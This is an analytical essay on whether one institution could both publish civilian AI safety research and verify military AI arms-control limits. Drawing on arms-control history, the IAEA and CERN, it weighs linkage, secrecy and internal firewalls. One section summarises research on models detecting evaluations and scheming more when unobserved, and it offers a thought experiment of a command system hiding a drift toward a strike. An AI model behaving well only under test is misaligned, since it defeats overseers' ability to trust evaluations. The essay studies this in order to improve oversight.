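# Whether civilian AI safety science and military AI control can share one institution

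## What the two kinds of work are, and what it means to share an institution

Civilian AI safety science is research on making AI systems reliable, testable and aligned. It is done for general use and normally published. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Military AI control consists of agreements between states that limit or regulate military uses of AI, together with the talks and checks that support them. Many AI researchers also use "control" for technical methods of containing a model that might misbehave, but the word is not used in that sense here.

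Both kinds of work need people who understand how advanced AI models behave. That is the simplest reason to ask whether one institution could do both, and whether alignment researchers would keep sharing their results if it did.

### What civilian safety science produces

Safety scientists produce tests, training methods and published findings. A test, usually called an evaluation, gives a model a set of tasks and scores what it does. A well-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they preferred. The findings appear in papers and in reviews of the whole field. A team of more than 30 people wrote one such review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. The report summarises evidence for governments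 and makes no specific policy recommendations.

Openness helps this work because it lets outsiders find mistakes. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published 1,000 transcripts and five questions for finding out whether AI models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) re-examined that method and found two faults. Needham's group had chosen the questions for how well they worked on one model, GPT-4.1, and they could understate the abilities of other models. The results also varied with which company's model had written the answers in the real-use transcripts, enough to change the ranking of the models under study. Li's team could find these faults because the questions and transcripts were public. They also released their own software and data, so other groups can check their work.

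Civilian AI safety science is not fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* lists developers' incentives to keep important information proprietary among the obstacles to managing AI risk, and those incentives would exist even without military interest in AI.

### What military AI control produces

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of military AI applications posing substantial risks to public safety, strategic deterrence and the global balance of power. This work produces limits, inspections and channels for handling incidents.

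A limit is a promise about conduct, such as the American and Chinese leaders' agreement of November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or data, that a state is keeping an agreement. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors at military production sites check that nobody there is developing especially powerful new weapons. It rates the idea as feasible within two to four years and names political will and the loss of privacy as the main barriers. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. An incident channel is one example, like the one that China and the United States agreed to set up in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US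 agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Why secrecy pays here takes longer to explain, since an agreement that nobody can check seems worth little. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the problem as a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, the rival has only its own spies and satellites, and a deal can hold only if

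δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, G is how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than caught and punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the saving the two states share by not racing or fighting, and the bracket is the chance that the rival finds out, either because the weapon appears (λ) or because intelligence catches a failed attempt (τ).

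Inspectors raise τ, which makes a deal easier to keep. But they also see the base, its defences and anything else on site, which would help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a serious military advantage, and often no level of inspection does both. Between the world wars the great powers limited the construction of their largest warships, which spies could verify. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required because it feared showing its weaknesses. Soviet governments objected to on-site inspection for much of the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. Even when a treaty allows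 intrusive inspections, states may leave them unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention authorises "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place.

A second reason for secrecy is to protect the methods used to detect cheating. A state that publishes proof of another's violation may reveal how it got the proof, and so lose its means of catching the next one. A scientist gives up much less by publishing the evidence behind a claim.

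### Dual-use knowledge and classification

The two kinds of work are hard to keep apart because they mostly deal with the same things. Dual-use means usable for both civilian and military or harmful purposes, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. States that want to curb a weapon therefore risk curbing a valuable civilian product too. In AI, civilian and military uses are unusually close, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably will do so for both a hospital and an artillery unit.

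When a government decides that dual-use knowledge matters to its defence, its strongest tool is classification, which legally restricts information to people with clearance. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules. It says that the nation's progress "depends on the free flow of information", but that national defence has always required some exceptions. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines three levels by the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. The standard for the highest level, Top Secret, is "exceptionally grave damage".

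Two minor rules in the order matter more directly for a shared institution. Under one, unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information is presumed to damage national security. Treaty data that another state gives an American agency in confidence would therefore be presumed secret on arrival. Under the other, classified information is not automatically declassified when identical or similar information leaks, so a scientist with clearance may have to stay silent about a result that outsiders are already discussing.

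### A test that both sides would want

A test of whether signs of an evaluation change a model's behavior needs two measurements.

One question is whether the model can tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues showed models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They scored each answer 1 for an evaluation or 0 for real use, and averaged the scores over as many as five differently worded questions. They then measured each model by the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each company did best among that company's models, so the stronger models released since then probably do better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that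 a detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of traditional test runs as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of conversations with real users.

The other measurement is whether a model behaves differently under test and in use. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) define this difference as the rate of a behaviour under test minus its rate in use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and its developer promises a rate of no more than 10% in use. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the promise fails although the test seemed to support it. They also prove that a score averaged over tests and real use cannot reveal the gap. Over an equal mix of the two, a model that behaves well in every test and badly in every real case gets the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

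The worry has some experimental support. A model's covert misbehaviour rose when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they inserted such reasoning. Connecting the two measurements remains hard. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether an exchange was a test does not reveal whether it noticed during the task.

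A university group would want this test because many other safety results depend on it. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, a published finding that it is honest is weak evidence that it will be honest with customers.

A defence ministry has the same problem with higher stakes, since it tests equipment in peacetime and uses it in war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A model that behaves differently when tested could also pass its trials and fail in use, and more trials of the same kind would not expose the fault. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that outwardly follows protocol perfectly while its internal reasoning moves towards a strike. This is a thought experiment, but a ministry would want a way to rule out such behaviour.

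The test for whether a model behaves differently under inspection might decide whether treaty inspections are worth anything. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons. A missile emits the same neutrons whether or not an inspector is present, but a model might follow a treaty's limits during an inspection and ignore them in the field.

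So all three would want the test to exist, but a state could have at least three reasons to object to publishing it. First, developers can train against a public test, teaching a model to pass without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a disclosure dilemma, and their partial remedy is to keep some components of the test back and change the methods over time. Second, the results could reveal which cues make a military model act as if it were in a test, and an enemy could try to reproduce those cues on the battlefield. Third, measuring the gap requires records of real use. The UK AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's work with a coding assistant, as the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes. For a weapon, the equivalent records would be operational logs, which few armed forces would release to a university or a foreign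 inspector.

The test is also hard to place under the best available advice on what rivals can safely share, because it is an evaluation that verification would need. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that research on verification is among the easier subjects for cooperation and evaluations among the harder ones, partly because techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve it.

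### Four degrees of sharing

"Sharing an institution" can mean several arrangements, and an argument against one of them may leave the others untouched.

1. One staff and leadership. The people who write the test for a journal also help to inspect military sites, and one director answers for both. Any secret the institution holds may sit with someone who also publishes.
2. One body with separate departments. The departments have a common head, budget and founding charter, but internal walls keep staff, data or decisions in one part away from another. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it, is the usual model.
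3. Separate bodies at one negotiating table. Researchers and inspectors have different employers, while governments bargain over scientific cooperation and military limits in the same talks. This permits issue linkage, where agreement on one matter depends on agreement on the other.
4. Separate bodies that only exchange results. Inspectors use the published test, researchers learn whatever the inspectors are free to tell them, and neither side has a say in the other's budget, staff or negotiations.

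The list runs from the closest tie to the loosest, but a looser tie does not necessarily protect research better. A single body with strictly separate civilian and military divisions could protect its scientists' right to publish better than two separate bodies whose governments have made a data exchange conditional on a weapons deal.

### Five signs that research sharing survives

Civilian research is already partly closed, so looking at it at one point in time can't show how a shared institution has changed it. It is more useful to compare the researchers with themselves before the institution was shared, or with similar researchers elsewhere. Five things are worth comparing.

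1. How much the institution publishes. Counting papers is only a start, since an institute could put out twenty harmless ones and hold back the one that mattered. Code, data and negative results belong in the count.
2. How long publication waits. Pre-publication review is a check, voluntary or compulsory, of research for security risks before it appears. A check that takes a month costs little. A year's delay to a test of current models could make it useless, because developers would have replaced those models by the time anyone read the results.
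3. Who may join or attend. Clearance rules, nationality rules and travel bans can shrink a field while every paper still comes out on time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of both publication blackouts and travel restrictions on AI researchers as governments come to see civilian advances as militarily valuable.
4. Whether rival countries' scientists exchange data. Bucknall and colleagues separate coordination, where parties endorse common goals and pursue them in parallel, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. The statement that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024 is coordination, and signatures of that kind do not count here. Joint work does, and there is a baseline for it: since 2017 American authors of AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers have no foreign author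 at all.
5. Who can block a release. It may be the authors, their director, a minister or another government. A veto can matter even if nobody ever uses it, because researchers may avoid subjects that would invite one. Two of the authors of *EvalDetectBench* work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the work still came out with its software and data. That is good evidence of what the institute's staff can publish, but it does not settle who could have stopped them.

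## The case for joining them and the case for keeping them apart

Most people whose arguments bear on this question were answering a slightly different one. Those who give reasons for joining mainly want to bring military AI under some kind of control, and think diplomats can't do it without AI researchers. Those who give reasons for separation want civilian research or regulation to make progress, and expect military matters to slow it down or close it off. Some of the writers below hold both views. They disagree about how much a shared institution would add to ordinary cooperation, and what harm it would do.

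### Too few experts for two institutions

Few people can tell whether an AI model is dangerous. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues for separate civilian and military processes, but it also observes that the expertise needed to write technical standards sits largely in a small number of private organisations. A safety institute, a defence ministry and a treaty inspectorate would all recruit from the same small group of experts. They would also want access to the same models and often the same tests, such as the test for behaviour under evaluation.

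Talks on military AI have already suffered from the shortage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that defence officials led the first efforts to regulate AI weapons, with little input from scientists. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. Most weapons now in use or close to use don't do this, so a treaty built on that definition would regulate very little.

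Verification also needs scientists because much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The inspectors who distinguished the SS-20 missile from the SS-25 relied on physical measurements that trained experts on either side could check. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a neural network do, have not produced evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive. Somebody has to invent the instruments before anyone can write them into a treaty, and the most likely inventors are people who now study models for civilian purposes.

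The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement. Daley also warns that work on AI can't take two decades, and suggests short rounds of tests in which agencies, companies, chip makers and independent scientists find out what each monitoring method detects and what information it leaks.

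But an inspectorate that needs researchers does not have to employ them. Fujimoto and Benz themselves ask for formal collaboration between safety researchers and arms control specialists, and for meeting places like the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms in world politics. The case for a common institution also depends on the claim that outside advisers would fall behind, because someone who sees a military system twice a year can't keep up with a technology that changes every few months. That claim is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

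### Telling military AI from civilian AI

A better reason for joining the two is that it may be impossible to tell where civilian AI stops and military AI starts. To explain why this matters for agreements, Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers produce them differently, whether armed forces deploy the technology in recognisable patterns, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more inspection.

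Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as each additional unit gets cheaper. High integration makes inspection more dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing also sees many others.

Vaynman and Volpe compared these ratings with the record of arms control for 24 technologies. Putting the two properties together gives four combinations:

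| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: failed talks or no agreement |

The bottom row matters most for AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors inside the plant can tell which it is doing. States let inspectors in because they learn little there about the rest of the country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they didn't raise any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that West Germany wasn't building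 a bomb.

By contrast, the superpowers' talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. By then satellites were used for targeting, navigation, shipping and surveying, and a thorough inspection would have revealed much of this activity. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases like this, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspection would reveal a lot.

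They expect AI to fall into it because any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, and because AI is spreading into nearly every military and civilian activity. They conclude that efforts to control military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest that governments try to regulate what states do with AI rather than what they possess. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

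Both sides can use this theory. It favours a single institution if outsiders can't tell military from civilian AI, because a body that checks military limits will then have to look inside civilian companies, and a body that examines only civilian AI will often be examining systems that armies use too. But integration is a reason to keep the two apart, since a state that fears what inspectors might learn will also fear a visiting researcher who shares an office with them. If the dead zone is real, joining them has little to offer anyone, because there would be few military limits to verify and civilian researchers would have accepted the secrecy without gaining much from it.

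The forecast about AI is less well supported than the historical pattern behind it. Vaynman and Volpe excluded from their data technologies that only enhance other weapons or serve as components of them, and much military AI fits that description. They say the excluded technologies would have fitted the theory, since no agreements limit them, but they grant that states had little to gain from such limits.

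Daley adds that training a leading model takes thousands of chips, a lot of power and a large cooling system, all of which are fairly visible. In that respect AI is more like a missile silo than a vaccine factory. But the same chips may serve research, commerce, intelligence and the armed forces, and an inspector who checked the size of one training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power. Daley proposes monitoring that the inspected state can audit, so that it knows what the inspectors collected and kept, but says it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state.

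### What the proposals for joining say about military use

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and share its benefits. The atomic agency's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield quotes that clause and adapts it so that the new agency would ensure that nobody develops or deploys the most advanced AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner".

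The adapted clause might let the agency help with a well-tested targeting system on a well-guarded server, because such a system is arguably neither unsafe nor insecure. The original wording bars the atomic agency from helping with any bomb, even a safe one.

Belfield's lighter forms of monitoring also can't distinguish civilian from military use. In one of them, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects secrets and would work for a hospital's model or an army's, but it can't enforce a limit that applies only to armies. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely, partly because of fears about Chinese espionage. Such an agency could harmonise safety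 rules among its members, but it could not verify military limits between the United States and China.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power only for military AI, to avoid hindering civilian innovation. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and call for research to test this. But if armies and companies use the same chips, someone still has to decide which computations are military.

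They also give the argument against their own position. The Biological Weapons Convention never acquired a verification system, because governments and private industry both had interests at stake, research ability had spread around the world, and most of the technology was dual-use. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. They reply that this difficulty makes the problem more urgent, which is fair, but urgency does not make verification more feasible.

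Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go furthest towards a single institution, without limiting weapons at all. They argue that nuclear disarmament frees money for better things, whereas giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up the medicine and wealth it could bring, so neither country will do it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so whichever country is ahead could bring the other level at once, but neither government would trust the other to hand over its best model. So they propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and funding the result so well that no rival could match it. Both governments would take the same base model, adapt it to their own values and run it on roughly equal computing power. Neither army would gain a decisive lead, and with no race to win, both countries could take more care over alignment.

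The plan works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every secret one. Each government would still need the usual kind of verification to know that the other had no better model hidden away. Under the plan, the two governments would also share research with each other but would not have to publish it. If the laboratory's models gave both armies an edge over everyone else, both governments would have a strong reason to keep the research secret.

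### A bargain that needs both halves

Governments may also join the two subjects because neither would succeed alone, a practice called issue linkage. Suppose states A and B are discussing limits on military AI and an exchange of safety research, and each would gain or lose the following hypothetical amounts per year.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Military limits | −2 | +5 |
| Research exchange | +4 | −1 |
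| Both together | +2 | +4 |

State A refuses the limits on their own, perhaps because it is ahead in military AI. State B refuses the exchange on its own, perhaps because it expects to give away more than it learns. Combining the limits and the exchange leaves both states better off, so both can sign. B could instead offer A money for accepting the limits, and any amount between 2 and 5 a year would suit both, but paying a military rival is hard to defend at home. Research access can replace the payment. For alignment researchers, this may be the best argument for joining the two, because without the limits they would have no exchange.

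The cost is that the exchange now depends on the limits. Suppose the linked deal has an 80% chance of surviving each year, and an exchange that stands by itself has a 95% chance. The difference needn't come from any fault in the research. If the limits had about an 84% chance of their own, and the failure of either half ended both, the linked deal would survive a year with probability 0.84 × 0.95, or about 80%. After five years the chances are:

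Linked: 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

Free-standing: 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

So the linked exchange has about a 33% chance of still running, against 77% for the free-standing one.

Linkage can still make sense, because with the payoffs in the table B would never agree to the exchange by itself, and a 33% chance is better than none. The comparison matters when both sides could have agreed to the exchange without linkage.

If B gained 1 a year from the exchange instead of losing 1, both states would accept it without any limits. If each deal delivers its gains at the end of every year it survives, the exchange alone delivers them about 4.3 times in five years on average, and the linked deal about 2.7 times. A then expects about 17 from the exchange alone and 5 from the linked deal. B expects about 4 from the exchange alone and 16 from the linked deal, because it values the limits so highly. B therefore has a motive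 to withhold an exchange it would accept by itself, in order to get the limits as well. The two governments' combined gain is about 21.5 either way, so an official adding up national interests might see no difference between the deals, but researchers would lose more than a year and a half of exchange under the linked deal.

Supporters of linkage can reply that 80% is too low. A state that cheated on the limits would lose the exchange, so the exchange might deter cheating, but only if the state values it more than what it would gain by cheating. Weapons treaties also end for reasons unrelated to scientific exchange. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A research programme that relied on the treaty for its legal basis would have lost that basis the same day, however good its science.

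### Keeping the military out by charter

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the clearest example of separation. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and, in the same sentence, requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules support each other, because a laboratory has less reason for secrecy without military customers and weapons work is harder to hide there if it has to publish.

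Other articles protect the arrangement. The directors and staff may not take instructions from any government. Member states must make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them. An amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it in writing, so one government could block a later attempt to allow military work.

CERN's Convention also lets a member withhold information when it thinks disclosure would harm its security, and each member keeps its own laws on who may enter the country. The duty to publish covers only what CERN itself discovers. An AI institute with this charter could publish every test it developed without ever having access to a military model.

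*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), whose contributors include John Ellis and Agustin Sabio-Vera, calls for more institutions to adopt such rules. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, declares that people can use its results only for peaceful purposes. That promise is broader than CERN's and harder to keep, because a laboratory can decide what its staff work on but can't choose who reads its published results.

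CERN's subject also made it easier to keep its work civilian. Its Convention confines it to "pure scientific and fundamental" research and closely related work, and most results about high-energy particles are far from any use in weapons. Alignment research has direct military uses, so a civil clause at an AI institute would keep its staff off military projects, but those projects could still use its findings.

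### Civilian rules first

Trager and colleagues would regulate civilian AI separately from military AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A certified country would regulate AI to an agreed standard and refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. It might also have to stop selling those countries specialised chips. The scheme excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain that they expect such systems to need a distinct regulatory approach.

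The longer report gives three reasons for putting civilian AI first. First, private companies lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, so international rules looked feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it would delay everything else.

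They still call regulating military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel. They also expect separate civilian rules to bring military control sooner than a combined approach would, because armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers, and because inspectors could practise on civilian systems the techniques they would later need on military ones.

The scheme also keeps foreign inspectors away from the companies. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the international body would check the regulators. Trager and colleagues prefer this partly because they fear that some states would use a monitoring organisation to obtain leading laboratories' technology. A body that also handled military agreements would give those states more to look for.

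The weak point is the boundary between civilian and military systems, which depends on who built them. As Fujimoto and Benz note, defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military applications on the companies' general models. Such a model would count as civilian while the company trained it, and might count as military only after the contractor had changed it. By then the civilian regulator would have examined most of what the army was going to use, so the regulator's files would interest an enemy even if its charter didn't mention weapons.

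### Boundaries inside universities and companies

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want civilian and military AI research separated within each university and company. They ask each institution to publish its own rules for protecting civilian research, disclose military funding and affiliations, and keep civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money apart. They also want students and junior researchers to do classified work only if they choose to. They are concerned about pressure in both the United States and China. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has proposed military AI centres inside universities, and China has a policy of fusing civilian and military research. Once national security officials partly govern a department, they can influence what it publishes, whom it hires and which foreigners it works with.

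In a war, the civilian staff of a shared laboratory might be at risk because of their colleagues' military work. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Nobody has settled how this applies to models, data centres or researchers that serve both civilian and military purposes.

Yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want AI researchers to help write the rules for AI weapons. They propose a voluntary consortium of states that would agree on how a weapon should perform in unfamiliar conditions and under stress. Each government would then test its own weapons with its own staff. Researchers could contribute methods without access to military secrets, so the arrangement is close to one where separate bodies exchange only results. It would help openness more than trust, since a rival has little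 reason to believe a government's test results for its own weapons. They suggest the consortium could also verify compliance, but that would be hard without the details each government had kept to itself.

Civilian AI safety work can involve secrets even when it is kept apart from military work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organisation and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Their argument supports keeping military work out. But Ding, who studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A purely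 civilian AI safety exchange could face the same difficulty.

### When one job pays better than the other

Even without government interference, a joint institution might neglect one of its jobs. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of this problem, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and an employer chooses how to reward each task.

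A simple version has two tasks. Let *s* be the effort that staff put into published safety research and *m* the effort they put into military verification. Each unit of *s* brings them a reward of *a*, and each unit of *m* a reward of *b*. The reward may be pay, promotion, a bigger budget or a minister's attention. Effort also costs them something:

cost = ½*s*² + ½*m*² + *γsm*

The number *γ* describes how the tasks interact. If it is positive, work on one makes work on the other harder, for instance by using up the same hours. Staff add effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which means that *a* = *s* + *γm* and *b* = *m* + *γs*. Solving for research effort gives:

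*s* = (*a* − *γb*) / (1 − *γ*²)

Suppose *γ* = ½ and the rewards for verification and research are both 1. Staff then put ⅔ of a unit of effort into each task. If the reward for verification rises to 1.5 and the reward for research stays the same, effort on verification doubles to 1⅓. Effort on research halves to ⅓, even though nobody has cut the research budget or forbidden anyone to publish.

Rewards for different tasks diverge because employers can measure some tasks better than others. If a measure depends heavily on luck, staff whose pay follows it bear a risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it. So the employer rewards the badly measured task weakly. An employer who cares about that task may then have to weaken the reward for the well-measured task too, or staff will shift their effort to it. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain fixed wages in jobs where the employer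 could measure output well.

The model predicts that the job that is harder to measure will suffer, but which job that is depends on the institution. People who favour separation can argue that it would be safety research, because a ministry can count inspections and see whether a report arrived before the next round of talks, while the value of an alignment result may take years to appear. But it could also be arms control. Papers and citations are easy to count, whereas successful arms control often consists of nothing happening, and few outsiders can judge secret work. Ambitious staff might therefore chase publications and neglect the treaty.

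One remedy in the model is also to give the easily measured work and the hard-to-measure work to different people. That is a reason for separate staff, which two departments of one institution could have, as long as their shared director's credit doesn't all come from one department.

The conclusion reverses when the tasks help each other, so that *γ* is negative. With *γ* = −½ and both rewards at 1, staff put 2 units into each task. Raising the reward for verification to 1.5 lifts verification to about 2.7 and research to about 2.3. A test that exposes models which behave well only under observation might have this effect, since improving it for inspectors also advances the science. The model is also a poor guide if military money pays for new staff instead of diverting existing ones, or if scientists care enough about open research to keep doing it whatever the rewards. An institution that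 answers to several governments with different aims is also more complicated than an employee with one employer.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree first about what inspectors need to see. If chip counts, power use and tamper-proof logs can show whether a state is keeping an agreement, the inspectorate needs engineers and has little need for alignment researchers. But it would be hard to do the job without those researchers if inspectors have to know how a model will behave. The answer may differ between agreements, since a cap on the size of training runs is much easier to check than a rule about which decisions a weapon may make.

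They also disagree about how much governments value research exchange. Linkage creates an exchange only if at least one state would otherwise refuse it. If both would accept it anyway, linkage puts the exchange at risk for the sake of the limits. The survival rates of 80% and 95% are invented, but scientific exchanges have survived disputes over weapons, and researchers could use that history to check whether a 15-point gap is realistic.

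A third dispute is over whether military secrecy would restrict civilian research at a joint institution. Supporters of joining have to believe that the institution can protect military data while publishing its civilian work freely, and that foreign governments will trust it to do so. Supporters of separation expect the secrecy rules to spread to civilian work, and expect foreign governments to treat everyone at the institution as a possible spy.

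Finally, they disagree about the sign of *γ*. Security work may bring safety researchers money, model access and publishable problems, or it may take up their time with results they have to keep secret. Government AI institutes have done both kinds of work long enough to provide some evidence.

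## The middle position: one institution with internal walls

One institution could both publish AI safety research and check limits on military AI if it separated the two jobs internally. It would keep inspection data with the inspectors, assign each employee to only one of the jobs, and give whoever judges treaty violations no say over what researchers publish.

Belfield's International AI Agency would need walls like these because it would both promote research and monitor compliance. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects visits to data centres to raise information-security problems much like those of nuclear inspections, and asks for pilot projects to find procedures that don't spread what the inspectors learn.

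Three existing bodies show how such walls work. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates also help their members with peaceful technology. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing dual-use technologies* that this help gives states a reason to join. The body that monitors nuclear tests has gradually opened its data to civilian scientists.

### Nuclear help in return for inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, offers states a bargain under its Statute. A state that wants help with a civilian nuclear project applies to the Board of Governors. If the Board approves, the state promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. If the state breaks its promise and doesn't correct the violation, the agency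 can stop the help and take back its equipment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, loosened the link between help and inspections. Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, even if they receive no help or their help ends. The agency's richer members still provide help as part of the political bargain for inspections.

The IAEA now has one department for safeguards and another for technical cooperation, with opposite rules on information. A state that receives help must give the agency all the resulting scientific information, and the agency must make it available to members in an accessible form. Inspection data stays inside the agency, and under its safeguards rules from the 1960s, an employee who learns a secret during an inspection may tell only the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised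 because their safeguards duties require it. An official who manages a country's cancer-treatment project therefore has no right to read the inspection file on that country.

Governments have insisted on this wall as inspections became more intrusive. While governments were drafting stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, the IAEA's Board wanted strict confidentiality for the information the agency received and for "the entire verification process". Companies depend on the wall too. When an American nuclear firm asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restrict what goes to the inspectors, the NRC takes into account the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets.

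The public gets summaries, such as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, which reports how many states the agency inspected and which of them changed their agreements. Confidentiality has sometimes covered methods as well. IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which explained to governments how the agency plans inspections and reaches conclusions about a whole country, went to the Board marked "Restricted Distribution". An outside scientist would want to check that kind of reasoning. If an AI inspectorate treated its methods the same way, the test for whether a model behaves differently under evaluation could end up on the closed side of the wall, even though the test contains no state's secrets.

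In a complaint that the IAEA circulated in 2021, Iran's mission in Vienna described two decades of leaks of confidential information from the agency as a critical challenge to Iran's cooperation. Iran had a motive to discredit the inspectors, who had found it in violation of its obligations. But even an unfair complaint can hurt an inspectorate, because it may make other states less willing to share information.

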